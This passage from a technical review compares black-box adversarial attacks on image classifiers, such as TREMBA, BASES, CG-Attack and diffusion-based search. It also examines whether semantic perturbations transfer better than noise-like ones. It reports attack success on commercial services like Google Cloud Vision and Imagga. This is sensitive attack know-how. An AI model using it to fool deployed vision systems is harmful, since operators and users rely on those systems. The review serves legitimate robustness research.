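The experiment suggests that a learned space has to offer more than a good average set of directions. It does not show that TREMBA's training is wasted, because a fixed list of directions is more limited than TREMBA's decoder, whose directions can change with the code. Lord and colleagues did not test TREMBA itself, because its tanh function ties it to a limit on each pixel.

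### Searching the weights of an ensemble

BASES, the attack by Cai and colleagues, searches a far smaller space. The attacker collects N source models and gives each a weight, with the weights adding up to one. For any choice of weights, ten gradient steps on the image reduce the combined loss

w₁L₁(x + δ) + … + w_N L_N(x + δ),

where Lᵢ is the attack's loss on source model i. The result is one perturbation, which the attacker submits to the victim. In effect the weights are the code and the gradient steps are the decoder. With N = 20, the code has only 20 numbers, against 1,568 for TREMBA.

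The first query uses equal weights of 0.05. If it fails, the attacker picks one model and makes two new perturbations, one with that model's weight raised by 0.005 and one with it lowered by 0.005. The attacker queries the victim with both, keeps the better one, and moves on to the next model.

Cai and colleagues compared BASES with TREMBA, GFCS and an ODS attack on 1,000 ImageNet-like photographs. The table gives the average number of queries for targeted attacks, with the success rate in brackets.

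| Attack | Numbers searched | Source models | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | ResNeXt-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASES | 20 | 20 | 3.0 (95.9%) | 1.8 (99.4%) | 1.8 (99.7%) |
| TREMBA | 1,568 | 4 | 92 (89.2%) | 70 (90.5%) | 100 (85.1%) |
| GFCS | 1,000 | 20 | 101 (89.1%) | 76 (95.2%) | 86 (92.9%) |
| ODS | 1,000 | not given | 261 (49.0%) | 266 (49.7%) | 270 (42.7%) |

P-RGF almost never succeeded at targeted attacks in this test. BASES could make at most 50 queries per image, and the other attacks could make up to 500. The perturbation budget was 16 out of 255, or about 0.063, twice what Huang and Zhang allowed in their main experiments. The larger budget helps explain why TREMBA needed far fewer queries here than in its own paper. TREMBA also attacked different target classes from the other methods.

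The comparison between TREMBA and GFCS is the most direct evidence on the value of a trained embedding. TREMBA did better after only a few queries, and GFCS caught up after about 100. In untargeted attacks, TREMBA averaged 2.4 to 7.5 queries and GFCS 14 to 16. The embedding therefore matched or outperformed source gradients, although TREMBA had a fifth as many source models. But GFCS can attack any target class without first training a generator.

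BASES's much larger lead is harder to attribute to its search space. Its 20 source models included close relatives of all three victim models, such as VGG-16, DenseNet-161 and ResNeXt-101. On DenseNet-121, the first perturbation, which weighted the source models equally, reached the target class on 75.5% of images. Since the attack averaged 1.8 queries, the remaining successes must have taken only about four queries each. BASES is therefore largely a transfer attack from a big ensemble, with a short search for the images where transfer fails.

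In a fairer comparison, Cai and colleagues gave BASES the same four source models as TREMBA, though they ran this version of BASES on only 100 images. They report that BASES still did better when queries were few, but that TREMBA could reach a higher success rate with more queries. With few source models, the trained embedding therefore seems to contain successful perturbations that no weighting of the models produces.

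How much the weights themselves contribute is also uncertain. After four or five queries, the attacker has changed two of the 20 weights, each by about a tenth. As Cai and colleagues write the algorithm, each new perturbation seems to start from the best one so far, so it also benefits from ten more gradient steps. Their plot of a victim's loss for different weightings of three models shows that weights can matter, but measuring the effect would require comparing BASES with a version that takes the same extra steps and keeps the weights equal.

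Another of their experiments gives clearer evidence about the search. They started from the same equal-weight perturbations but continued with Square Attack, which searches pixels. On DenseNet-121, Square Attack succeeded on only 33.9% of the images where the first perturbation had failed, even with up to 500 queries. This brought the total success rate to 83.8%, compared with 99.4% for BASES. Both attacks had the same starting point, so BASES must have done much better because it kept using the source models instead of switching to pixels.

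BASES uses more computation to save queries. On the graphics card that Cai and colleagues used, making one perturbation took 2.4 seconds with four source models and 18 seconds with 20. With 20 models, three queries therefore take nearly a minute, and 50 queries take 15 minutes. TREMBA's decoder, by contrast, makes each new perturbation in a single pass.

The small code also depends heavily on which models the attacker has. In a test on victims that return only a label, Cai and colleagues used an ensemble with just one transformer. They prepared a sequence of perturbations by attacking VGG-19, then tried them in order on six other networks. Almost every attack succeeded on five of the networks, but on the sixth, a large vision transformer, success began at 18% and rose only to 63%.

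On Google Cloud Vision, BASES changed the top label for 91 of 100 photographs, using an average of 2.9 queries. This sample is ten times the size of TREMBA's, and the result confirms that perturbations made on public ImageNet networks often transfer to a commercial service.

### Learned distributions of perturbations

Two other attacks train a generator but search it differently from TREMBA. AdvFlow trains a normalizing flow, an invertible network, only on ordinary photographs, as AutoZOOM does with its decoder. It searches the flow's codes with NES and clips each result to the perturbation budget. This is meant to give adversarial images nearly the same distribution as clean ones, which would make them harder to notice.

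CG-Attack is the attack from *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution*, whose flow learns from source models, as described earlier. It produces a perturbation η for the image x as follows:

η = g(z; x, φ), with z = μ + σz₀ and z₀ drawn from a standard normal distribution.

Here φ stands for the flow's many weights, and μ and σ are the centre and spread of the noise. Training makes perturbations η with a lower attack loss L more probable under the flow, with probability roughly proportional to exp(−λL(η, x)) for a positive constant λ. This requires only random perturbations and their losses on the source models, not adversarial examples.

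The attack keeps φ fixed and uses queries to adjust only μ and σ. The paper argues that the link between images and useful perturbations is similar for all networks, while the details differ from victim to victim. To shorten the flow's latent code, CG-Attack produces only smooth cosine patterns and enlarges them to full size, so it also relies on the smoothness that helped several attacks with no learned space.

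The table shows the lowest and highest values across four ImageNet networks for untargeted attacks at ε = 0.05. For each victim network, the other three were the source models.

| Attack | Source models | Mean queries | Median queries | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Attack | yes | 77–210 | 1–21 | 97.3–100% |
| TREMBA | yes | 196–332 | 81–131 | 96.7–100% |
| SignHunter | no | 219–316 | 48–124 | 100% |
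| P-RGF | yes | 336–528 | 172–284 | 94.7–97.3% |
| Subspace Attack | yes | 533–632 | 224–322 | 93.1–96.3% |
| AdvFlow | no | 695–1,023 | 364–748 | 95.5–99.3% |
| NES | no | 1,395–1,725 | 586–664 | 81.6–91.2% |

CG-Attack had the lowest mean number of queries on every network. AdvFlow did better than NES but needed more than twice as many queries as SignHunter, a search method that uses no trained network. SignHunter guesses only the sign of each gradient value. It flips the signs of large blocks first, then of smaller ones, and keeps the flips that help. As with AutoZOOM, a model of natural images helped the attacker less than a good search method did.

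TREMBA's averages of 196 to 332 queries in this comparison are suspiciously high. Huang and Zhang's own untargeted attacks at the same ε averaged 8 to 27 queries, and Cai and colleagues measured averages below 8 at a slightly larger ε. The victims here were different, and TREMBA had three source models instead of four, but these changes seem too small to explain the gap. NES needed only about twice as many queries here as in Huang and Zhang's tests. The TREMBA generators may therefore have been poorly trained, in which case the table is weak evidence about whether CG-Attack is better than TREMBA.

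In a further experiment, the source models were trained on five CIFAR-10 classes and the victim on the other five. In untargeted attacks, TREMBA still succeeded on 91% to 95% of images, with averages of 168 to 226 queries, compared with 82 to 126 when the source and victim shared their training data. CG-Attack succeeded on at least 98%, with averages of 104 to 137. A perturbation that fools a model of five classes can therefore help against a model that has never seen those classes, so what transferred here was more general than the features of classes the models shared. However, SignHunter, which uses no source models, needed only 138 to 166 queries in the same test, so TREMBA's source models no longer gave it an advantage.

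The last test was on Imagga, a commercial tagging service. The aim was to remove a photograph's original top three labels, a stricter condition than changing only the first. CG-Attack succeeded on 17 of 20 photographs, SimBA on 14 and TREMBA on 13. The sample is too small to rank the three methods reliably.

### Searching while a diffusion model makes the image

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used an existing generator, Stable Diffusion, in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*. Stable Diffusion makes pictures by starting from noise and removing it in steps. It works on a latent, a compressed version of the picture with one forty-eighth as many numbers. The attacker trains nothing and needs no source model.

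The attack first runs the last five of the 20 denoising steps backwards, which turns the photograph into a partly noisy latent. It then runs those five steps forwards to remove the noise. Before the first step and after each of the five, it queries the victim model with decoded images to find a small change to the latent that makes a wrong class more likely. Each of these six updates uses up to 120 queries, so the attack makes at most 720 queries per image.

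Chen and colleagues tried six search methods on eleven victim models, including several transformers. The victims' accuracy averaged 89.4% before the attack. The best search method lowered it to 12.1% with 720 queries, while the best transfer attack they tested lowered it to 17.7%. Their images also stayed statistically closer to real photographs.

This lead of 5.6 points is not strong evidence for searching the latent. The transfer attack made no queries, and its figure is an average over single source models. An ensemble would probably have transferred better. Chen and colleagues also did not run the same search methods on pixels. They set no limit on how much any pixel could change in the final image, so the results are not comparable with TREMBA's. The images scored only about 0.68 on SSIM, a similarity measure that gives identical images a 1, although some of that loss may come from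 compressing and rebuilding the photograph.

With 360 queries, search methods that change the whole latent at once reduced accuracy to 21% to 27%. Square Attack reduced it to 37.7%, and SimBA, which changes one number at a time, to 79.6%. Square Attack seems to lose the advantage it has on pixels when it searches a decoder's latent space instead.

Updating the latent between steps also helped. When Chen and colleagues used all 360 queries on the first noisy latent, which is closer to how TREMBA searches a single code, ResNet-50 kept 34.5% accuracy instead of 21.8%. Part of the benefit of updating may come from larger total changes, because their limit applies to each update separately.

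They also tested whether the diffusion model could help by steering the picture towards another class. At each step, the attack uses one query to find the victim model's second most likely class, and the diffusion model then removes noise as if the picture partly belonged to that class. Guidance alone left ResNet-50 with 85.2% accuracy and a vision transformer with 88.8%. Changing the latent directly, without guidance, lowered accuracy to 20.8% and 24.0%, and doing both lowered it to 14.2% and 17.3%.

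Weak guidance towards a rival class, as represented by a generator of natural images, therefore had almost no effect by itself. It helped only when the search also followed the victim model's scores. However, the guidance acted in only five steps, against a pull towards the original class. Chen and colleagues note that stronger guidance can add visible features of the rival class to the image, but they did not report how well stronger guidance works alone. The result is still evidence against the idea that any hint of another class is enough to fool a network.

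### What pixel search can now do

SignHunter's results show that NES is no longer a good measure of what pixel search can achieve. *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent example of pixel search. It visits pixels one at a time and tries all eight ways of moving each pixel's three colour values up or down by ε. It keeps the best of the eight if that lowers the victim's loss. It uses a source model only to order the pixels, starting with those where the model's gradient is largest.

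Pixel search is practical for small images. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 4 on the 0-to-255 scale, GreedyPixel fooled the victim on every image, using an average of 1,997 queries. Larger images need more queries. A 224×224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, and visiting each one once takes 401,408 queries. On ImageNet photographs, GreedyPixel fooled ResNet-50 60.0% of the time with up to 20,000 queries, 89.2% with 50,000 and 98.1% with 100,000. These attacks were untargeted, but their perturbation limit was half the one Huang and Zhang usually used.

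Wang and colleagues also tested GFCS, which did surprisingly badly. Within 20,000 queries it succeeded on 42.2% of photographs on ResNet-50, 71.5% on VGG-19 and 24.0% on a vision transformer, while GreedyPixel reached 60.0%, 84.7% and 37.8%. The reported averages on ResNet-50 are similar, at 12,217 queries for GFCS and 13,152 for GreedyPixel, but they seem to include each failure as 20,000 queries. If so, GFCS was much faster when it succeeded, taking about 1,600 queries per success compared with about 8,600 for GreedyPixel.

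The smaller budget probably explains some of these failures. But Lord and colleagues found that GFCS still worked well when they cut the maximum Euclidean length of a perturbation to 5, which is shorter than Wang and colleagues' limit allows. The source model may have been a bigger problem. Wang and colleagues used an apparently adversarially trained ConvNeXt, whose gradients may differ greatly from those of an ordinary ResNet-50. Two other attacks that rely on source gradients also did badly with the ConvNeXt, although both worked well when the source and the victim were the same network.

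GreedyPixel depends less on the source model and gains less from it. With the pixels in random order, it succeeded against ResNet-50 on 54.9% of photographs, only five points fewer than with the source model's order. When Wang and colleagues ordered the pixels by the victim's own gradient, success rose to 86.1%. The source model's order therefore gave about a sixth of the improvement that the victim's gradient gave.

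## What makes a perturbation semantic, structured or noise-like

Huang and Zhang credit TREMBA's success to semantic patterns in its perturbations, which look like fish scales when the target class is tench and like feathers when it is a bird. Perturbations built by repeated gradient steps look like random noise. Huang and Zhang argue that networks usually rely on patterns such as scales to classify images, so a perturbation containing them should work on many networks.

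This argument combines three properties that do not always occur together. A perturbation may be spatially regular, with smooth patches, stripes or repeated shapes. It may be recognisable, meaning that people can tell which class it resembles. It may also contain features that networks other than the source model respond to. One premise of the argument is that recognisable features are also the ones many networks share.

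Huang and Zhang magnified the perturbations ten times and printed them beside a photograph of the target class, so a reader already knows what to look for. They report no test with people who did not know the target.

### How to measure each property

The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which the JPEG image format also uses, gives a measure of spatial regularity. It writes an image as a weighted sum of cosine waves, from broad ones that span the whole picture to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. For a d×d image X, the weight of the wave with frequencies j₁ and j₂ is

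V(j₁, j₂) = N(j₁) N(j₂) Σ X(i₁, i₂) cos[π(i₁ + ½)j₁/d] cos[π(i₂ + ½)j₂/d], summed over all pixels (i₁, i₂).

The constants N preserve Euclidean length, so each squared weight measures how much of a perturbation lies at that frequency. Random pixel noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, while a smooth perturbation is concentrated at the low ones. Fine, regular stripes are concentrated at a high frequency, so a perturbation can be structured without being smooth.

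*A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) divides the spectrum into 64 bands and calls bands 0 to 32 low and 33 to 63 high. It also points out that when an attack keeps only the sign of each value, some low-frequency content becomes high-frequency because gradual changes turn into sharp edges. TREMBA's tanh function probably has a similar effect when it pushes many pixels to their limit.

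Measuring recognisability requires showing people a perturbation, usually magnified, asking which class it resembles, and comparing their accuracy with chance. The strength of the evidence depends heavily on which answers people can choose from. In one experiment from *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), people saw an image that a network had misclassified and chose between the network's label and one other, with five example photographs of each. A correct answer shows only that the image looks more like one class than the other. Picking the right class from a list of twenty is much stronger evidence that people recognise it.

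The simplest way to test whether other networks respond to a perturbation is to give them the perturbation without the photograph and record the labels they assign. This test would miss any perturbation that works only in combination with its photograph. A more demanding alternative is to train a new network on perturbed images and see what it learns.

### Regular patterns that show no class

Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, tested smoothness without any class features. They gave random weights to the lowest-frequency waves, set the rest to zero, and added the resulting blotchy noise to 1,000 ImageNet photographs. At equal Euclidean length, this noise changed ResNet-50's prediction more often than random pixel noise did, and class features cannot explain the difference because the weights were random. The noise worked best when they kept the lowest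 eighth of the frequencies in each direction, which leaves 2,352 of the 150,528 dimensions.

They also ran an attack with full access to the network, once on all the pixels and once within these 2,352 dimensions. Both versions succeeded on every image. The smooth perturbations had 2.5 times the mean squared change of the all-pixel ones, so they were about 1.6 times as long. Under the rule from Fawzi and colleagues described earlier, a random subspace of this size would require perturbations about eight times as long as the all-pixel ones. The low frequencies therefore contain far more useful directions than a random subspace would. Success fell in smaller spaces, to 95.5% with 588 dimensions and 56.0% with 147.

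Guo and colleagues suggest that networks respond strongly to low frequencies because most of the content of natural photographs lies there. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) tests whether any other space of the same size would work as well, using masks that keep only the low, middle or high frequencies, or a random selection. Guo and colleagues cite these experiments as showing that perturbing only the high frequencies does not give the same benefit.

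Patterns with sharper edges can also fool a network without resembling a class. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González, 2018) uses two formulas that graphics programmers use to draw textures such as marble. Perlin noise blends random slopes between the points of a grid, and a sine function then turns the result into curving bands. Gabor noise scatters many small striped patches over the image. Each pattern depends on only four adjustable numbers, such as the width of the bands, and drawing it requires no network or training data.

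Co and colleagues added 1,000 patterns of each type to 5,000 ImageNet photographs, changing each pixel value by at most 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. Inception-v3 misclassified 22.3% of the unaltered photographs. The error rate was typically 27.0% with random pixel noise and 57.7% with the median Perlin pattern. The strongest Perlin pattern raised it to 73.2% and also caused many errors on other networks.

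Most of these patterns did not push images towards any particular class. For about 80% of the Perlin patterns, the network assigned no single label to more than a tenth of the perturbed images. Co and colleagues think the patterns disturb the simple edge and texture detectors in a network's early layers. These detectors often look like Gabor patches themselves.

A few patterns resembled real objects. One Gabor pattern caused Inception-v3 to label 37.8% of the misclassified images "window screen", and Perlin patterns often led to "brain coral", "maze" or "shower curtain", all classes that a repeating texture can resemble fairly well. The fish scales and feathers in TREMBA's perturbations are also repeating textures, so these perturbations may combine a general disturbance of early layers with features of the target class. The disturbance alone could be enough for untargeted attacks, but targeted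 attacks also have to raise the score of one chosen class.

### Features that networks use and people do not notice

Perturbations that look like noise can still contain a lot of information about their target class. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

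E[y·f(x)] > 0.

It is robustly useful if it still agrees on average when an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation for each image:

E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] > 0.

A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images but fails this second condition. Ordinary training has no reason to avoid such features, because it rewards anything that helps to predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues think that adversarial perturbations often work by changing them, and tested the idea as follows:

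1. They trained an ordinary classifier on a set of labelled photographs.
2. For each training photograph, they chose a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that always moved to the next class in the list.
3. They took 100 gradient steps to find a small perturbation that made the classifier predict the target class. On CIFAR-10, its Euclidean length was at most 0.5.
4. They saved the perturbed photograph with the target class as its label. A picture that plainly shows a dog might now have the label "cat".
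5. They trained a new network on these seemingly mislabelled pictures alone.
6. They tested the new network on ordinary, unperturbed photographs with correct labels.

The table gives the accuracy on the ordinary test photographs. Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's animal classes into nine broad ones.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
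| Perturbed, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, target classes set by the fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. When the target classes are random, the visible animal or vehicle is unrelated to the label, so the new network must have learned almost everything from the perturbations. A perturbation can also slightly alter robust features, and Ilyas and colleagues cite a follow-up analysis which found that these changes could account for a little of the accuracy.

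The fixed rule excludes this explanation. Under it, every dog has the same wrong label, so a network that learned to recognise dogs by their visible shape would misclassify them in the final test. The network still scored 43.7%, so the perturbations must have contained features that also help to classify real photographs.

Ilyas and colleagues expect perturbations that contain non-robust features to transfer, because networks trained on similar data are likely to learn similar features. But not every adversarial perturbation contains them. Ilyas and colleagues mention a counterexample by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that do not transfer and cannot be used to train a new network to classify well.

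These results weaken the contrast between TREMBA's semantic perturbations and noise-like ones. Perturbations produced by iterated gradient steps look meaningless but can still contain general features of the target class. If TREMBA's perturbations transfer better, the reason can't simply be that the others contain only noise.

### Universal perturbations

An ordinary adversarial perturbation is made for one image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that a single small perturbation can make a network misclassify most natural images. Universal perturbations often contain visible shapes, so they are useful for testing whether recognisable features are also the ones networks share.

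In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) gave a network a photograph, a perturbation, and their sum as separate inputs. They recorded the raw scores of all 1,000 classes for each input, then calculated how strongly the sum's scores correlated with the photograph's and with the perturbation's.

The method was first checked on sums of two ordinary photographs. In 445 of 1,000 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs. The correlations correctly indicated which one in 96% of these cases.

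They then tested a universal perturbation aimed at "sea lion" on the VGG19 network. The network's scores for the perturbed photograph correlated more strongly with its scores for the perturbation alone than with its scores for the original photograph, which had a correlation close to zero. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the perturbation supplies the features and the photograph acts like background noise, although a person sees almost only the photograph. As further support, they made universal perturbations using unrelated photograph collections, and these worked almost as well as ones made with ImageNet photographs.

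A perturbation made for a single photograph gave the opposite result. The network's scores for the perturbation alone were only weakly related to its scores for the photograph with the perturbation added, much as they were for random noise, even though the perturbation changed the label. Zhang and colleagues explain that such a perturbation forms features only together with its photograph. This fits the relabelling experiment, where the new network always received each perturbation added to its photograph. Testing perturbations by themselves can therefore make noise-like ones seem less meaningful than they are.

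Zhang and colleagues saw sea-lion-like shapes in their universal perturbations. The source networks also responded to these shapes, but networks from a different family almost never predicted "sea lion". Features that people recognise and one network uses may therefore have little effect on another.

Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, compared the two types of perturbation more directly. They cut random 80×80 patches from universal perturbations and found that the patches most effective at producing the target class were also the easiest to recognise by eye. The visible shapes therefore affect the network. Universal perturbations also kept some of their effect when shifted sideways or up and down, whereas the effect of ordinary perturbations fell to chance after a shift of more than eight pixels.

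They then repeated the relabelling experiment on ten balanced groups of ImageNet classes. A network trained with ordinary perturbations reached 74.5% accuracy on clean photographs, but one trained with universal perturbations reached only 23.2% (guessing gives 10%). The universal perturbations looked more like their class but were much less useful for learning to recognise it. Part of the gap may arise because images share universal perturbations, which gives the new network fewer patterns to learn from.

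Park and colleagues also made perturbations that had to work on whole groups of images, and varied the size of the group. Accuracy fell from 74.5% for perturbations made for one image to 34.3% for those shared by 16 images and 19.1% for those shared by 256. Recognisable shapes became obvious only in groups of about 64 or more. Much of the useful information had already been lost at smaller group sizes, so the shapes probably did not cause the loss.

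TREMBA uses one decoder for all images, which may help explain the scales and feathers in its perturbations. If so, these patterns might appear whether or not they help the perturbations transfer.

### Recognisable features hidden in noise

Some perturbations look like noise only because their recognisable part is too faint to see. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, tried to make that part visible by averaging. They took 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes and made untargeted perturbations for each one on 270 networks. For each network they used ten copies of the photograph with slightly different random noise added. This gave 2,700 perturbations per photograph, which they averaged into one.

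To see why this works, suppose every network's perturbation consists of a shared pattern plus noise that is independent between networks and five times as long as the pattern. Averaging over 270 networks leaves the pattern unchanged but divides the noise's length by √270, or about 16. The pattern is then about three times as long as the remaining noise.

Menn and colleagues magnified the averaged perturbations and asked people to match each one to one of the 20 classes. For perturbations from one standard gradient attack, people were right 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% expected from guessing. The study did not test people on single-network perturbations, but it tested both types on VGG-16, which was not one of the source networks. VGG-16 correctly classified 5.5% of the single-network perturbations and 56.0% of the averaged ones.

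However, people recognised the photograph's original class, not a wrong one. For a shark, the averaged perturbation showed the outline of a shark with light and dark reversed, so adding it to the photograph weakened the shark's own features. Menn and colleagues call this the masking effect. Such a perturbation is semantic, but it differs from TREMBA's scales, which would add features of the target class.

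They did find added features in some targeted attacks. When the target was "tiger", the averaged perturbation gave a Siamese cat orange fur and clearer stripes. When it was "cock", a hen's crest became larger and redder. They chose closely related pairs of classes for these attacks. For very different classes, such as a car and a snake, they say that the added features differ between networks and tend to cancel out in the average. This is a problem for Huang and Zhang's explanation, because TREMBA has to get all sorts of photographs classified as a tench.

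Menn and colleagues also tested which part of the averaged perturbation lowers accuracy most. Four test networks correctly classified 81.8% of the original photographs. Perturbing only the area inside the object's outline lowered this to between 32.2% and 37.0%, while perturbing only the background lowered it to between 60.6% and 69.0%, even though the background was larger. They take this as evidence that recognisable features are critical to the attack. But the perturbation inside the outline may also contain noise that networks respond to and people don't, and networks may be more sensitive to any change where the object is.

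Their results suggest another explanation for the relabelling experiment. The new networks may have learned from faint features of the target class that people could also recognise if the noise were removed, rather than from features people can't understand. The recognition test doesn't establish this, because it used untargeted perturbations while the relabelling experiment used targeted ones.

### When the new label is no longer an error

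A perturbation that adds enough features of another class may make the new label correct. If an attack gives a hen a full crest and a cock's plumage, "cock" is a reasonable answer. Experiments normally compare the classifier's answer with the label of the original photograph, which assumes the perturbation hasn't changed what the picture shows. Co and colleagues describe the limit on pixel changes as a proxy for this assumption.

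The proxy is usually adequate at the budgets in Huang and Zhang's ImageNet tests. The fish scales are easy to see in the published examples because they are magnified, but on a photograph of a dog they would be a faint texture at most, and the picture would still show a dog. TREMBA's perturbations can therefore contain features of a tench without making "tench" the correct label.

The limit is less reliable as a measure of what people notice. Co and colleagues point out that low-frequency patterns are more visible than high-frequency ones of the same size, and *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) makes the same criticism of earlier low-frequency attacks. Two attacks may therefore differ in visibility at the same ε, and comparing them this way could favour attacks that produce smooth perturbations. The limit is also the same for every pair of classes, although turning a hen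 into a cock takes a much smaller change than turning a car into a snake.

A more direct check is to ask people what the perturbed picture shows. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), 349 people looked at original and altered handwritten digits. When the attack had changed less than about 14% of the pixels, people recognised 95% of the samples as digits and named the correct digit for 90%, so most of the original labels were still right. These rates were only slightly lower than for unaltered digits.

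People's answers can depend on how quickly they respond. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), people had to choose between two incorrect classes. Perturbations generated using neural networks pushed their choices towards the target class, but the effect was statistically significant only when people answered quickly. A check on the true label should therefore give people enough time to answer.

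Such checks matter most for attacks that do not limit the final change to each pixel, such as the diffusion attack by Chen and colleagues. Guidance towards a rival class can add that class's features, so they also developed a version that keeps the original class's description and searches for a small change to its numerical encoding. With up to 60 queries for each update, this version lowered the victims' accuracy by a further 5.9 to 24.6 percentage points, depending on the search method. It raised FID, a measure of how far a set of images is from real photographs, by at most 0.7. But FID does not measure whether each image still belongs to its original class. Realistic photographs of cocks would score well even if the attack had started with hens.

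## Evidence on whether semantic perturbations transfer better

Huang and Zhang expect TREMBA's semantic perturbations to transfer better than noise-like ones. One test is to compare two perturbations for the same photograph, made with the same source models and budget, where people can see the target class more clearly in one than in the other. If Huang and Zhang are right, the clearer one will fool unseen networks more often, and it will do so because of the visible class features, not because something else both improves transfer and makes those features visible.

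The claim that semantic perturbations transfer better is more plausible for targeted attacks, which have to raise the score of one chosen class, than for untargeted attacks, which can succeed just by disrupting the features the network relies on.

### TREMBA's pictures and query counts

Huang and Zhang support the claim with their magnified pictures and TREMBA's lower query counts. Trans-NES, which starts its pixel search from a grainy gradient perturbation, used the same source models, budget and photographs as TREMBA, so these can't explain why it needed more queries.

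Other differences between the two attacks might explain TREMBA's better results. TREMBA's generator trained on 49,000 photographs with a margin of 200, while the starting perturbation for Trans-NES came from 50 gradient steps on a single photograph, with a margin of 100. The query counts also depend on how efficiently each attack searches, not only on how well its first perturbation transfers. The pictures and query counts therefore show only that TREMBA's perturbations look more like the target class and that TREMBA works better. A more direct test would check whether the TREMBA perturbations with the clearest scales also transferred best.

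The untargeted results suggest that features of a target class are not the main reason for TREMBA's lead. An untargeted attack has no target class whose features it could add, yet TREMBA still needed 4.5 to 12 times fewer queries than Trans-NES, compared with 7 to 8 times fewer when the target was tench. The untargeted generator may have learned to add features of some other class or to hide features of the correct one. Huang and Zhang printed magnified perturbations only from targeted attacks, so their images provide no evidence for either idea.

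### Running gradient attacks for longer

How well noise-like perturbations transfer depends heavily on how the attacker makes them. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, found that most earlier studies had stopped targeted attacks much too early, usually after 20 gradient steps or fewer. Untargeted attacks converge quickly, so stopping early does little harm, but targeted attacks keep improving for hundreds of steps.

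Zhao and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet-like photographs with a perturbation budget of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. They combined three existing methods for improving transfer, which add momentum, smooth the gradient, and randomly resize and pad the image before each step. When each method was used alone, only the random resizing made much difference to targeted attacks, presumably because it stops the perturbation from relying on exact pixel positions.

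They also changed the loss. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the source model's probability for the target class. Its slope with respect to the target class's raw score z is

−(1 − p),

which shrinks towards zero as the attack succeeds on the source model. At p = 0.999, the slope is a thousandth of its maximum. Zhao and colleagues replaced this loss with −z, whose slope is always −1, and called the result the Logit attack.

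They attribute the Logit attack's success to this constant slope, but that can't be the whole explanation. The attack rescales each gradient before adding it to the running average, then uses only the sign of the result, so a gradient's size should hardly matter. The gradients of the two losses also point in different directions, because cross-entropy lowers the scores of competing classes as well as raising the target's, while the Logit attack only raises the target's.

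With ResNet-50 as the source model and DenseNet121 as the victim, the success rates after 20 steps were 26.9% for the cross-entropy loss and 29.3% for the Logit attack. After 300 steps they were 42.6% and 72.5%, so a comparison that stopped at 20 steps would have missed nearly all of the difference.

These results suggest that Trans-NES had a weak starting point. It took 50 steps, which Huang and Zhang describe as ordinary gradient steps without random resizing. It also used the same type of loss as TREMBA's training, and Zhao and colleagues found that this type of loss transferred consistently worse than their own. The shared loss does not directly favour either attack, but a gradient attack can clearly do much better than the one Huang and Zhang compared with TREMBA.

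### A class-trained generator against a long gradient attack

The most relevant comparison by Zhao and colleagues is between the Logit attack and TTP, from *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021). TTP trains a separate generator for each target class. Each generator learns to perturb images so that the source model responds to them as it does to real photographs of the target class, both in its overall output and in the similarities between neighbouring images. The perturbations differ for each input image, and without a size limit they show the target class clearly. Zhao and colleagues judged from pictures of both attacks' unlimited perturbations that TTP's showed the class more clearly.

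TTP is therefore the more semantic of the two attacks, and both had access to the same source models. The table gives their targeted success rates for ten target classes.

| Budget (out of 255) | Source models | Victim | TTP | Logit attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet121 | 79.6% | 75.9% |
| 16 | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | 78.6% | 72.5% |
| 16 | four ResNets | DenseNet121 | 92.9% | 99.4% |
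| 16 | four ResNets | VGG16 | 89.6% | 97.7% |
| 8 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet121 | 37.5% | 44.5% |
| 8 | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | 46.7% | 46.8% |
| 8 | four ResNets | DenseNet121 | 63.2% | 92.6% |
| 8 | four ResNets | VGG16 | 66.2% | 87.0% |

TTP did better than the Logit attack only with the larger budget and a single source model. With four source models, the Logit attack did better in every comparison. One explanation is that training on many photographs, like combining several source models, discourages a perturbation from relying on the peculiarities of one image or one network. A gradient attack on a single network lacks this protection, so it would gain more when the attacker adds source models.

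Halving the budget hurt TTP more. Zhao and colleagues had expected this because they thought a perturbation that depends on visible patterns needs a large enough budget to form them. Another possible reason is that TTP produces an image with no limit and then clips it to the budget, so a smaller budget cuts off more of each pattern.

TREMBA's main experiments used four source models and a budget of 0.03125 (about 8/255). Under the same conditions, the Logit attack beat TTP by 21 to 29 percentage points. TREMBA might have done better than TTP here, since its generator was trained at this budget and uses tanh instead of clipping. But the Logit result contradicts the general claim that more recognisable perturbations transfer better when the budget and source models are the same.

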